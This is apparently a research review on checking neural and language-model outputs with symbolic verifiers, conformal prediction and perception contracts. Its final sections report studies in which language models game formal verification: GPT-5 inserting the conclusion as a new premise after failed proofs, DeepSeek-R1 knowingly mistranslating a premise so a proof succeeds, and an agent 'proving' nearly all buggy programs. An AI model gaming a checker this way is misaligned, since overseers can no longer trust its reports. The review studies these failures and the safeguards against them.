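- Blocksworld asks for a sequence of moves that rearranges a set of blocks.
- Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with misleading names for the actions and conditions.

In one version of the experiment, GPT-4 proposed an answer, then judged in a separate query whether the answer was right. If it judged the answer wrong, its criticism and all earlier attempts went into the next prompt, for up to 15 rounds. In another version, a conventional program did the checking. For graph colouring, the program was a single loop over the connections. A third version gave no feedback and repeated the original question until the program approved an answer or 25 attempts had failed.

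| Task | One answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Sound checker names the first error | Sound checker, 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 14% |

Self-critique made the results worse on every task except Blocksworld, mainly because GPT-4 rejected correct answers. In a separate test, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 correct plans in Mystery Blocksworld. It wrongly approved only 2 of the 500 Mystery Blocksworld plans it judged, so its measured soundness was 99.6%, but its recall was 3%. In plain Blocksworld, it approved a larger share of the correct plans but also approved 64 of 345 incorrect ones.

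Stechly and colleagues found that, without a checker, taking the most common of 15 sampled answers scored within two points of a single answer. They also argue that detailed feedback adds little, since fresh attempts did about as well. This holds for three of the tasks, but in Blocksworld the score was 60% when the checker reported only that an answer was wrong and 87% when it identified the first error. With 100 problems, that gap is too large to dismiss as noise.

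The experiment supports the LLM-Modulo proposal. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that language models should suggest candidate plans and supply approximate knowledge, while external checkers with an explicit model of the task decide which plans are valid. Kong and colleagues group LLM-Modulo with systems in which a model may ignore its tools. That seems unfair, at least to the experiment by Stechly and colleagues, where the checker, not GPT-4, decided when an answer was final. The more important difference is that the experiment had no fallback solver, and 86% of the Mystery Blocksworld problems still had no valid plan after 25 attempts.

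GPT-4 was released in 2023, so its error rates can't be used to estimate those of newer models. The names in Mystery Blocksworld did not affect the conventional checker, though, because it only tests whether each action's conditions hold.

### When a second model does the checking

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models tend to make the same mistakes, which makes a second language model less useful for checking the first. If two models each missed 10% of wrong answers independently, both would miss only 1%, but shared mistakes would raise that figure. On multiple-choice questions, the paper measures how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. This agreement is higher between models from the same developer or with the same basic architecture. It is also higher between more accurate models, so upgrading both models may make the second a less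 independent check.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the effect for judges, meaning language models that assess other models' answers. The errors of their ten main judges had an average pairwise correlation of 0.21. If n judges all have the same correlation ρ with one another, a standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

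For ten judges and ρ = 0.21, the formula gives about 3.5 independent judges, as Hossain and colleagues report. Adding judges soon stops helping, because the result never exceeds 1/ρ, which is less than five here. With the same correlation, the two models in the previous example would both miss 2.9% of wrong answers instead of 1%. The dependence was even stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

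Using a different kind of learned judge may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with specialised decision models as graders of text. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. Some of these may not be real errors, because the human graders who set the standard disagreed with one another. Even so, agreement between learned judges is weaker evidence of a correct grade than it appears to be.

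### Whether better models make checkers unnecessary

Critics of symbolic methods can point to many tasks, such as predicting protein structures, where large learned systems overtook systems built on hand-written knowledge. A capable enough model might solve constraint problems so reliably that a checker would have almost nothing to reject. Kong and colleagues call this the strongest objection to their position, and recent results have made it stronger.

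Part of their reply rests on *Sudoku-Bench* (Seely, Imajuku and colleagues, 2025), a collection of unusual Sudoku variants whose extra rules make memorised techniques less useful. The best language models solved fewer than 15% of them unaided in May 2025. Kong and colleagues report 33% for GPT-5, which came out that August. That is still low, but the best score had more than doubled in a few months and GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so the result is poor evidence for a lasting limit.

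Specialised networks have improved faster on *Sudoku-Extreme*, a set of 422,786 hard test puzzles in the standard format. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) lists three networks, each trained on only 1,000 puzzles. Two from 2025 solved 55.0% and 87.4% of the test set, and one from 2026 solved 98.75%. Kong and colleagues say that a purely neural system would refute their thesis if it broke the rules on less than 1% of unfamiliar problems. The newest network is close to that rate, although its training puzzles came from the same release as the test. Size alone does not explain the progress, since *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) reports scores of 0% for general models as large as DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters). Those scores come from earlier papers and do not cover the newest general models.

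In planning, the improvement has come from general models. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa and colleagues wrote 360 new planning tasks and checked the plans with a validation program. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, compared with 234 for the best conventional planner and none for GPT-3.5. Performance fell when the team replaced meaningful names with arbitrary ones, but Gemini 3.1 Pro remained competitive. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tests models alone and within a pipeline based on a formal planning language. On four sets of planning problems, including Mystery Blocksworld, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded about 97% of the time with or without the pipeline, while GPT-5.4 did much worse without it. The claim that language models can't plan no longer holds in general, but whether they need a formal pipeline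 depends on the model.

Kong and colleagues also cite a theorem that every trained model gives wrong answers on some inputs. This is a weak argument here, because the theorem does not show how often errors occur. There are also only finitely many 9 × 9 Sudokus, so a large enough network could in principle solve them all.

Their better argument is that average accuracy does not show whether a particular answer is correct. The network that solves 98.75% of the Sudoku-Extreme puzzles returns about 5,300 wrong grids, and a checker can find every one in a fraction of a second. A good average also does not carry over to new conditions, as the results with sparser Sudokus and tighter time windows show. Testing can establish that errors are rare, but to be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in 10,000 cases, a developer needs about 30,000 tests without a failure, on inputs like those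 the model will receive in use.

This argument matters less when errors are cheap. Suppose a delivery company plans 10,000 routes a year and 0.03% of them miss a time window. If a late delivery costs £50, the three failures cost £150 a year, less than an engineer would charge to write and maintain the rules. If a missed window spoils a transplant organ, the check is worth having even at a much lower failure rate. The benefit of checking also depends on where the errors arise. If a system misreads 1% of photographed puzzles and solves 0.1% of the rest incorrectly, a perfect check of the solving step removes only about one error in eleven, so improving the digit reader would help more.

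## From numerical scores to symbols

In the road scene, the interface turns each of the camera model's scores into a yes or no by comparing it with a cut-off, so the checker's verdict can depend on the cut-off as much as on the image.

### How the cut-off changes the verdict

Suppose the model scores one part of an image 0.62 for Red, 0.55 for Green and 0.48 for TrafficLight, and the interface switches a label on if its score reaches the cut-off. The table shows the results of applying the three road rules at four cut-offs.

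| Cut-off | Labels switched on | Broken rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Red, Green, TrafficLight | Not both Red and Green |
| 0.5 | Red, Green | All three |
| 0.6 | Red | Red implies TrafficLight |
| 0.65 | None | None |

The output at 0.65 passes only because the model detects nothing. An engineer who chose the cut-off with the fewest violations could therefore get a system that misses traffic lights. The ROAD-R rules would prevent this because they reject an empty output. If a rule set permits empty outputs, the number of violations is of little use without the number of missed objects.

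Engineers can also give each label its own cut-off. With cut-offs of 0.6 for the colours and 0.45 for TrafficLight, the same scores produce the labels for a red traffic light, which satisfy every rule. The new cut-offs remove the violation without adding any evidence that the lamp is red.

A third option is to leave uncertain labels undecided. If scores between 0.4 and 0.6 count as unknown, only Red has a definite value, and the rules entail that TrafficLight is on and Green is off. This is more cautious than forcing every score to a yes or a no, but the thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 still need to be justified.

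### Testing the scores as probabilities

If the scores are supposed to be probabilities, the checker can test them without any cut-off. Red and Green exclude each other, so the probability that one of them is on is the sum of their probabilities. Both imply TrafficLight, so

P(Red) + P(Green) ≤ P(TrafficLight).

Here the left side is 1.17 and the right side is 0.48. The scores therefore contradict the rules whichever cut-off the interface uses.

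Many networks compute a separate score for each label, and nothing in the calculation makes the scores consistent with one another. Marra and colleagues note that limiting an output to the range from 0 to 1 does not make it behave like a probability. In their example, a network receives the probabilities of two independent events, 0.7 and 0.2. The probability that both occur is 0.14, but an ordinary network can learn to output a different number.

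The general test asks whether any way of spreading probability over the permitted situations would produce the scores. Let pᵢ be the score for label i, and let wₛ be the probability of permitted situation s. The scores are coherent if there are numbers wₛ such that

- wₛ ≥ 0 for every permitted situation s;
- Σₛ wₛ = 1;
- for every label i, the wₛ of the situations in which i is on add up to pᵢ.

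This is a linear feasibility problem, where the task is to determine whether a list of linear equations and inequalities has a solution. The road rules permit four situations: no traffic light, a red light, a green light, and a light that is neither red nor green. To match the scores, the probability of a red light must be 0.62 and that of a green light 0.55, while the probabilities of all three situations with a traffic light must add up to 0.48. The probability of a light that is neither red nor green would then have to be −0.69, so there is no solution.

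The problem can become very large because each permitted situation adds an unknown. With 41 labels, the ROAD-R rules would give about 5 million unknowns. A solver does not have to list them all, because if there is a solution, there is one that uses at most 42 situations (one more than the number of labels). Even so, George Georgakopoulos, Dimitris Kavvadias and Christos Papadimitriou showed in 1988 that the problem is NP-complete for propositional rules.

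Scores can pass the cut-off test without being coherent, and vice versa. Scores of 0.9 for Red, 0.3 for Green and 0.95 for TrafficLight become a red traffic light at a cut-off of 0.5, which the rules permit, but they are incoherent because the scores for the two colours add up to 1.2. If exactly one of three labels must be on, scores of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 are coherent, but a cut-off of 0.5 turns every label off, which breaks the rule.

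Some systems instead treat the scores as independent probabilities and calculate the chance that the rules are satisfied, which the semantic loss also uses in training. For the scores 0.62, 0.55 and 0.48, it is about 0.41. *Neurosymbolic Conformal Classification* (Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia, 2024) also describes a version that keeps only the permitted combinations and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. The red light then gets 33%, the green light 25%, no traffic light 22%, and a light that is neither red nor green 20%. Red is still the most likely answer, but a probability of 33% is little reason to approve it.

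The independence assumption is also wrong here, because a lamp that is red cannot be green. Treating the labels as independent gives a probability of only 0.77 that they satisfy the rules, even for the coherent scores of 0.45 for Red, 0.45 for Green and 0.95 for TrafficLight. The feasibility test avoids this error because it allows any dependence between the labels.

### Why calibration does not certify an output

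A model is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies. For example, about 90% of the images where it gives Red a score of 0.9 should show a red light. If a checker approves "the light is red" for 1,000 such images, it will be wrong about 100 times even when the model is perfectly calibrated, because the score does not distinguish those 100 images from the rest.

The match can also hide large differences between conditions. Suppose 80% of these images come from daytime driving, where the model is right 95% of the time, and 20% come from night driving, where it is right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy is 90%, so the model looks calibrated, but a score of 0.9 is far too high at night.

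Calibrating each label separately does not make the scores coherent. Suppose 40% of images contain a traffic light and a model gives TrafficLight a score of 0.4 every time. That score is calibrated, even though it doesn't distinguish one image from another. Suppose the same model also recognises red lights without error, giving Red a score of 1 when one is present and 0 otherwise. Those scores are calibrated too. But on images with a red light, Red has a probability of 1 and TrafficLight only 0.4, which contradicts the rule that every red light is a traffic light.

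Networks are often badly calibrated. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (2020) considers a simple method that collects labels until their scores add up to 90%. Because the scores are inaccurate, the resulting sets contain the true label less than 90% of the time. An engineer can correct this using held-out images with known labels. If sets with a total score of 93% contain the true label 90% of the time, the engineer uses 93% as the cut-off. Conformal prediction is a form of this correction that guarantees how often the sets contain the true label.

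### Prediction sets with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers. For a yes/no label, the set can contain "yes", "no" or both.

To build the sets for Red, an engineer takes 999 labelled images that were not in the training data. For each image, the engineer records the score the model gave the correct answer, counting the score for "no" as one minus the score for "yes". The tenth lowest of these scores becomes the limit. For a new image, the set contains every answer that scores at or above the limit.

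These sets contain the correct answer at least 99% of the time. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 999, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores. The set misses that answer only if its score is among the ten lowest, which has a 1% chance of happening. With n labelled images and an allowed miss rate of α, the limit is the kth lowest score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. The scores do not have to be calibrated, or even be probabilities, for this guarantee to hold.

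The engineer repeats this for Green and TrafficLight. Each of the three sets misses its correct answer at most 1% of the time, so the probability that at least one of them does is at most 3%. All three sets therefore contain their correct answers at least 97% of the time, even if their errors are related. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) states this result for any number of outputs.

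The checker then lists the combinations that can be formed from the three sets and removes those that break the rules. It approves a claim only if the claim is true in every remaining combination. Suppose the true labels obey the rules and all three sets contain the correct answers. The true combination is then one of those that remain, so every approved claim is true. A wrong approval can happen only when a set has missed its correct answer:

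P(wrong approval) ≤ 1% + 1% + 1% = 3%.

Suppose the limit for each label in the road scene is 0.4. "Yes" for Red has a score of 0.62 and "no" has 0.38, so the set for Red contains only "yes". For Green and TrafficLight, both answers score above 0.4, so both sets contain "yes" and "no". The sets allow four combinations, but the rules permit only one of them, a red traffic light. The checker accepts the claim that a red traffic light is present, even though the scores left two of the three labels undecided.

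These are the same scores that failed the coherence test. The conformal guarantee still applies because it covers the error rate of the whole procedure, not the coherence of one image's scores. A cautious designer could require both tests. The 3% limit would still hold, because adding the coherence test can only turn approvals into rejections or abstentions.

If the rules remove every combination, the checker must abstain, because every claim is trivially true of an empty list, just as every claim follows from contradictory premises. An empty list means that a set does not contain its correct answer or that the image is an exception to the rules.

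Ledaguenel and colleagues note that removing combinations that break the rules preserves the guarantee only if all true labels obey those rules. If 2% of real scenes break a rule, perhaps because a faulty lamp shows red and green together, the limit on wrong approvals rises from 3% to 5%.

The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, which means the labelled images and the new one would be equally likely to appear in any order. Random draws from the same source meet this condition. The guarantee does not cover an engineer who collects images by day and uses the system at night. Consecutive video frames are also a problem, because 999 nearly identical frames provide much less information than 999 separate scenes. An attacker can break the condition deliberately, and *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that attacks on the input often greatly reduce coverage.

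The 3% limit is calculated over all cases, not just the approved ones. If a checker approves 100 of 1,000 images, the guarantee allows an average of 30 wrong approvals, or 30% of its approvals. Expected measured soundness would still be at least 97%. A user who sees only approved claims needs a separate estimate of how many of those are wrong.

Adding labels makes the sets less useful. To keep a joint guarantee of 97% for 41 labels, each set may miss its correct answer only about 0.07% of the time. The engineer needs at least 1,366 labelled images to set such a limit, and the sets will more often contain both answers. Ledaguenel and colleagues avoid dividing the 3% error allowance among the labels by treating a whole combination of labels as one answer. Their set contains every combination whose probability is above a single limit t. Since the probabilities add up to one, the set holds fewer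 than 1/t combinations, so a limit of 0.01 leaves at most 99. An inaccurate model needs a much lower limit, and the set may then become too large to use.

### Experiments with neurosymbolic programs

*Uncertainty Quantification for Neurosymbolic Programs via Compositional Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Park and Bastani, 2024) passes prediction sets through a program that uses a network's labels. For example, if one object is certainly a person and another is either a person or a dog, a program that counts people returns "one or two". The method met its coverage guarantee on handwritten digits and everyday photographs, with sets of reasonable size.

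Bortolotti and colleagues tested a related method on systems that first predict intermediate facts, called concepts, and then use rules to derive a final label. In a chest X-ray task, the concepts are symptoms and the label is the number of symptoms present. The method builds one set of concept combinations and another of labels, each designed to contain the correct answer 90% of the time. It then removes any combination that fits no label in the other set, and any label that fits no combination.

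The table shows the results for the concepts. Each cell gives the average number of combinations and how often the true one was among them.

| Task | Single best answer | Before removing combinations | After removing combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1 (47%) | 5.3 (91%) | 2.9 (83%) |
| Objects and their attributes | 1 (43%) | 6.3 (92%) | 5.9 (84%) |
| Restaurant reviews | 1 (18%) | 75.1 (90%) | 53.5 (83%) |
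| Pairs of handwritten digits | 1 (13%) | 100 (100%) | 12.1 (90%) |

Removing combinations reduced coverage in every task. Removing them with correct rules alone would not reduce coverage, but the method also uses the label set, which can be wrong. When the label set misses the true label, the method may remove the true combination as well. The two 10% error rates add up to 20%, so the method guarantees only 80% coverage. All four results are above that.

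The digit task encourages networks to learn symbols with unintended meanings. The single best answer was right about both digits only 13% of the time, and the concept sets initially contained all 100 possible pairs. The size of these sets shows how unreliable the network's digit labels are, but sets calibrated on the final answer alone, without labelled digits, would not reveal the problem.

These sets are often too large for checking detailed claims. The sets for restaurant reviews contain 53 possible readings on average, so a checker that requires all of them to agree would probably abstain on most specific claims, though it might still approve broader ones, such as that the overall rating is not the lowest. *Conformal Structured Prediction* (2024) builds sets from a limited number of nodes in a hierarchy, which makes them easier to read. For a question about a date, such a set could contain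 one decade instead of ten separate years.

Barnaby, Chen and colleagues (2025) used conformal prediction in SmartLabel, a tool that asks a user questions to find the program they have in mind. If such a tool treats every label from a neural network as correct, one mislabeled image can make it discard the right program. SmartLabel found the intended program in 98% of its benchmark tasks, with fewer than five rounds of questions on average, while earlier methods found it in at most 65%.

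### Contracts for perception

When a network's output controls a machine, a small error in a score or measurement may not matter. A perception contract states how large the errors can be, so engineers can prove the rest of the system safe without analysing the network. Chiao Hsieh, Sayan Mitra and colleagues developed this approach for systems such as cars that use a camera to stay in their lane.

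Suppose a car must stay at least 10 metres behind the vehicle in front. Under the contract, the network's reported distance is within 2 metres of the true distance. The controller brakes when the reported distance falls to 15 metres, and the gap then shrinks by at most 3 metres. In the worst case, the true distance is 13 metres when braking starts and the gap shrinks to 10, so the car is safe if the contract holds. If fog increases the error to 4 metres, the car may start braking at a true distance of 11 metres, and the gap may shrink to 8.

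*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) defines two conditions a contract must meet. Conformance means the network's output stays within the contract's limits for every relevant state and environment. Correctness means the controller keeps the system safe for every output within those limits. A program can prove correctness using the equations of motion and the controller's rules. Engineers usually have to rely on tests for conformance, because nobody has a complete mathematical description of how fog changes an image.

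The contract starts from the true state, which is unknown while the car is moving. Miao and colleagues therefore reverse it by computing the set of true states that could have produced the network's output. The controller then acts as if the most dangerous of these were the true state. In the example, if the network reports 15 metres, the true distance is between 13 and 17 metres, so the controller acts on 13. They prove that the system remains safe if the set always contains the true state and if any action that is safe in a more dangerous state is also safe in a less dangerous one.

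They tested this in a driving simulator with three roads, six types of weather and three controllers, which gives 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car completed all 54 safely. With real perception networks, it left its lane or hit the vehicle in front in all 45 scenarios with fog and rain. The correction made 33 of these safe and increased the average completion time by only 2.8%.

In the other 12 scenarios, the computed set did not always contain the true state. Miao and colleagues produced the sets with a neural network trained on about 5,000 examples, and the sets contained the true state for 91.2% of the test data. If misses were independent, only about 1 in 10,000 runs with 100 observations would have none. Misses probably cluster, but some of the 33 successful runs still likely contained a few. The success rate is therefore evidence that the method works in the simulator,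 but it is not evidence that the proof covered those runs.

*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) also learns its contracts from data. A learned contract can adapt to complicated errors, but its guarantee depends on another trained model. A conformal set has a similar purpose and a known average miss rate, although a miss rate of 1% per observation would still be too high for a car that makes several observations per second.

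Corina Păsăreanu and colleagues used a probabilistic version for an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. They replaced the network with a table of how often it confuses one position with another, then calculated the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway. The result is only as reliable as the measured frequencies, but the method does not require the network to stay within fixed limits on every image.

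### Using a second network to express a rule

Some requirements refer to things that nobody can define in terms of pixels. "The car must slow down when a stop sign appears" is an example, because a formal definition would have to cover every position, angle and shape in which a sign can appear. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed training a second network to recognise stop signs. If f is the driving network and g is the stop-sign network, the requirement becomes

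if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate, for every image x.

A verifier can translate both networks into arithmetic formulas and search for an image that breaks this rule. If no such image exists, f slows down whenever g detects a stop sign. This result doesn't cover signs that g misses. If g never detects a stop sign, the rule holds for every driving network, including one that never brakes.

The method lets users state more requirements, but it puts a learned part back into the specification, so a check based on that specification is no longer purely symbolic. Xie and colleagues recommend training the second network on different data, preferably with a different design. This should reduce the errors that the two networks share but cannot rule them out.

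Xie and colleagues tested the idea on small networks that classified handwritten digits and German traffic signs. One requirement was that the main network choose a particular class whenever a specialised network recognised it. The verifier proved this for all the traffic-sign networks. For the digit networks, it found counterexamples in every case except one, where it ran out of time. The researchers suspect that the proofs succeeded because the traffic-sign images had a low resolution, only 16 by 16 pixels.

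The second network can also restrict a proof to realistic images. A verifier that searches all possible images often returns random noise as a counterexample, which is of little use to developers. Xie and colleagues added a network trained to reproduce the training images and excluded inputs that it reproduced badly. The counterexamples then looked much more like real digits. The resulting proof does not cover unusual real images that the added network wrongly excludes.

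### When rounding breaks a proof

Computers normally store scores as floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits, and the rounding can change whether scores satisfy a rule. For example, a rule might require the scores for Red and Green to add up to no more than the score for TrafficLight. Scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 satisfy this rule, but in standard 64-bit arithmetic 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3, so the checker rejects a permitted output. Rounding can also make the checker approve an output that breaks the rule. If Red and TrafficLight both score 0.5 and Green scores 10⁻¹⁷, the sum is slightly over the limit, but the computer rounds it to exactly 0.5.

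The order of operations also matters. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0 when calculated from left to right, but 1 if the two large numbers cancel first. Networks add thousands of numbers, and the order can depend on the processor, the software and how many inputs the computer handles at once. The same image might therefore score just above the cut-off on one machine and just below it on another.

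This is a serious problem for proofs about the network itself. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that a verifier can be sound for a network computed with exact real numbers and still be wrong about the same network in use. None of the verifiers they tested covered every way a computer might carry out the calculations. A checker that reads the finished output avoids this gap because it tests the numbers the network actually produced, though it still has to do its own arithmetic correctly.

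One remedy is outward rounding, in which the program keeps a lower bound, rounded down, and an upper bound, rounded up, instead of a single result. For 0.1 + 0.2, the bounds lie on either side of the exact sum, so the comparison with 0.3 is inconclusive and the checker can abstain instead of giving a wrong verdict. Szász and colleagues show that outward rounding is reliable for a proof about a deployed network if the verifier uses the same order of operations and precision as the deployed system. If the order is unknown or changes between runs, the bounds may miss a result that the network can produce.

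Another remedy is to add a tolerance, but its direction matters. If a checker allows the colours to exceed TrafficLight by 0.001, it no longer rejects the scores 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, but it can approve small violations. If it instead requires the colours to stay at least 0.001 below TrafficLight, it rejects some correct outputs but remains sound, because rounding errors smaller than 0.001 cannot cause a wrong approval.

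Exact arithmetic avoids rounding by calculating with fractions, as SMT solvers commonly do for linear rules, but it cannot undo earlier rounding. The stored versions of 0.1 and 0.2 are slightly too large and the stored version of 0.3 is slightly too small, so an exact checker that reads these values still finds a violation of 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. Similarly, if only the verifier uses exact arithmetic, its proof applies to an exact network rather than the deployed one, which rounds. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point, as a more promising alternative. Its rounding errors have a known limit that a proof can take into account, but the deployed network must also use fixed-point arithmetic.

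## Turning language into logic

Turning text into logic takes more than applying a simple cut-off. To check a chatbot's answer against a written policy, a system has to translate the policy into rules and the answer into claims, using the same symbols for both.

### One sentence through both translations

Suppose a library has the policy "A member can renew a loan until its due date, unless another member has reserved the book." The first translation turns this sentence into a rule:

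for every loan x: Renewable(x) if and only if today ≤ due(x) and not Reserved(x).

The translator has settled three points that the sentence leaves open. "If and only if" assumes that the policy lists every condition for a renewal. The sign ≤ allows a renewal on the due date. Reserved(x) refers to reservations in force today, not cancelled ones.

The library repeats this translation only when its policy changes, but the system performs the second translation for every answer. On Wednesday a member writes, "My copy of *Emma* is due on Friday. Can I renew it?" and the chatbot replies, "Yes, you can renew it." The system turns the question into the premise due(Emma) = Friday, adds today = Wednesday from its clock, and turns the reply into the claim Renewable(Emma). The checker finds the claim open, because nobody has stated whether another member has reserved the book. If the chatbot had replied,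 "Yes, unless someone has reserved it," the claim would be "if not Reserved(Emma), then Renewable(Emma)", which the rule and premises entail.

The two translations must also use the same symbols. If the reply is "you can extend it" and the translator creates a new symbol, Extendable, that no rule mentions, the reasoner can neither prove nor refute the claim, even if the policy clearly settles it.

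### Kinds of translation error

| Error | Example | Can a solver notice it? |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid syntax | The formula uses x without "for every loan x" | Yes, because it cannot read the formula |
| Missing exception | The rule leaves out reservations | No |
| Wrong scope | One overdue book blocks the renewal of all the member's loans | No |
| Wrong time | A reservation that someone cancelled last month still blocks a renewal | No |
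| Missing vocabulary | The list of symbols has none for reservations | Only if the formula uses a symbol that is not on the list |
| Added fact | The translator adds "nobody has reserved *Emma*" | Only if it contradicts another statement |

A solver would detect any of these errors that contradicted another rule, but a single wrong rule rarely does. The missing exception and the added fact each make the checker approve the chatbot's first reply, even if another member is waiting for the book. The wrong scope makes it reject correct replies to members with an overdue book.

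Syntax errors are the easiest to deal with. *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of a model translating "Green people are blue" but omitting the necessary "for every x", an error that a prover such as Prover9 can report. Better generation methods also prevent most syntax errors. *NL2LOGIC* (2026) builds each formula piece by piece as a tree. With a 2-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of syntactically valid formulas from 56% to 92% on one set of problems and from 25% to 94% on another.

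Errors of meaning are harder to catch because the formula is syntactically valid. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, sort them into mistranslations, omissions, fabrications and contradictions. A mistranslation can be as small as turning "Ann owes Ben" into "Ben owes Ann". Some errors help a proof succeed. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) warns about overly broad quantifiers, such as "all animals are mammals", from which a prover can validly derive that a particular lizard is a mammal.

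### How the formal language and its vocabulary affect accuracy

*Intermediate Languages Matter* (Beiser, Penz and Musliu, 2025) tested whether the choice of formal language changes how well models translate. Seven language models translated logic problems into four formal languages, and a solver worked out the answers. Two were different notations for first-order logic and used the same prover. The other two, Answer Set Programming (ASP) and Pyke, express knowledge as if-then rules. An answer counted as correct only if the solver could read the translation and reached the right conclusion.

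Averaged over the models, eight prompt styles and two problem sets, accuracy was 65.3% for first-order logic in its usual notation, 60.4% for the other notation, 53.9% for ASP and 45.8% for Pyke. The gap between the two notations is less than two standard errors, so it could be due to chance, but the gap between first-order logic and Pyke is too large for that.

The ranking does not hold for every model. Llama-8B averaged 52.0% with first-order logic and 6.8% with ASP, while DeepSeek-R1, given enough room to reason, did slightly better with ASP (88.8%) than with first-order logic (85.5%). A designer should therefore test the languages on the model the system will use. The language must also be able to express the rules. Beiser and colleagues left ASP and Pyke out of their tests on FOLIO, a partly expert-written set of problems, because it needs forms of logic that the two languages can hardly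 express.

Giving a model a list of symbols to use helps it translate sentences into logic. In *Advancing Natural Language Formalization to First Order Logic with Fine-tuned LLMs* (2025), Flan-T5-XXL translated 55% of sentences correctly without a list and 70% with an imperfect one.

These accuracy figures depend on the reference translations, which can be faulty. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NEUROSTAR*, audited four collections that pair English requirements with formulas in temporal logic. They removed 154 of the 318 pairs (48.43%), 60 because they were ambiguous, 76 because they were test items that also appeared in the training data, and 18 because their formulas were wrong, trivial or unsuited to runs of finite length.

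One ambiguous requirement tells a robot to go first to one place, then to a second place and stay there. It is unclear whether the robot may pass through the second place on its way to the first. The reference formula allows this, so a model whose formula forbids it gets no credit, although Saha and colleagues consider the stricter reading more natural. On one collection, removing the ambiguous examples raised the accuracy of ordinary prompting from 76.5% to 97.4%.

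Real laws are much harder to translate into logic than these benchmarks. Saha and colleagues had two language models, at two settings each, translate one collection of requirements averaging nine words and sections of the Virginia driving code averaging 273 words. All four translations had the same meaning for 86.7% of the short requirements, but for only 25.0% of the legal sections.

The main obstacle in the driving code was missing vocabulary. A language model had drawn up a list of 352 symbols for the whole code, but many sections needed terms that were not on it. For example, the section on aggressive driving describes several offences, including speeding and following too closely, but the system translated all of it as "always not aggressive driving". This formula is not exactly wrong, but it leaves out the law's definition of aggressive driving, so whatever program sets the symbol needs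 its own definition. The system often dropped speed limits, distances and county names in the same way.

### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Kim and colleagues studied whether language models distort a translation to make a proof succeed. They gave 303 problems to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, each with English premises and a conclusion to classify as true, false or uncertain. The models wrote formal premises and proofs in Lean, which cannot check whether those premises match the English ones.

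Models that wrote everything in one pass showed little sign of systematic distortion. When they were free to choose their answers, they were right in 94% to 98% of the cases they called true or false. When told to prove a conclusion that did not follow, they usually reported failure. A language model acting as judge examined 124 wrong answers from the one-pass tests and found the translation faithful in 95 of them, so most had some other cause.

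The results were worse when one call translated the premises and a later call wrote the proof. The second call was supposed to leave the premises unchanged, but GPT-5 added new ones in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases that the judge classified, the added premise was the conclusion. These additions tended to follow failed attempts at a proof. A program can easily catch them by comparing the premises before and after the second call. A system could also prevent them by inserting the approved premises into the proof file itself.

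DeepSeek-R1 made a less visible kind of error. In one problem, a premise was about winning at a place and the conclusion was about winning at an event, with nothing to connect the two. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were about the event, even though it had written in its reasoning that this would make the theorem trivial. The proof then succeeded, and comparing the two stages revealed no discrepancy. In another problem, it translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and the judge missed the mistake.

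*Neuro-Formal Verification* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a test in which an AI agent had to translate Python programs and their specifications into Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and prove the programs correct. Half of the 206 programs had bugs. The agent "proved" 98% of the correct programs and 98% of the buggy ones. The verifier was sound, but many of the proofs were about something other than the original program.

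Lahiri's remedy splits the work into stages and withholds the proof's goal from the translation stages. It also checks that the agent does not alter the translated program while searching for a proof. With these safeguards, the system gave verdicts on 128 programs, and 92% of those verdicts were correct. A language model that judged the programs directly answered every case but was right on only 72%. Different incentives may explain the contrast with Kim's one-pass results. Kim's models could answer "uncertain", whereas an agent that keeps editing until a verifier accepts its work has many chances to change the problem.

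Automatic repair can have a similar effect without deliberate distortion. VERUS-LM sends syntax errors and contradictions back to the language model to fix, but Callewaert and colleagues, who built the system, acknowledge that it has no way to check whether a formula is correct. On AR-LSAT, a set of questions from the American law school admission test, these repairs raised the share of translations that the solver could use from 60.2% to 98.7%, and the share of correct answers from 50.8% to 68.4%. But the share of wrong answers also rose, from about 9% to 30%. This tradeoff is good in an exam with no penalty for guessing, but may be bad for a checker, which would have abstained if the translation had been unusable.

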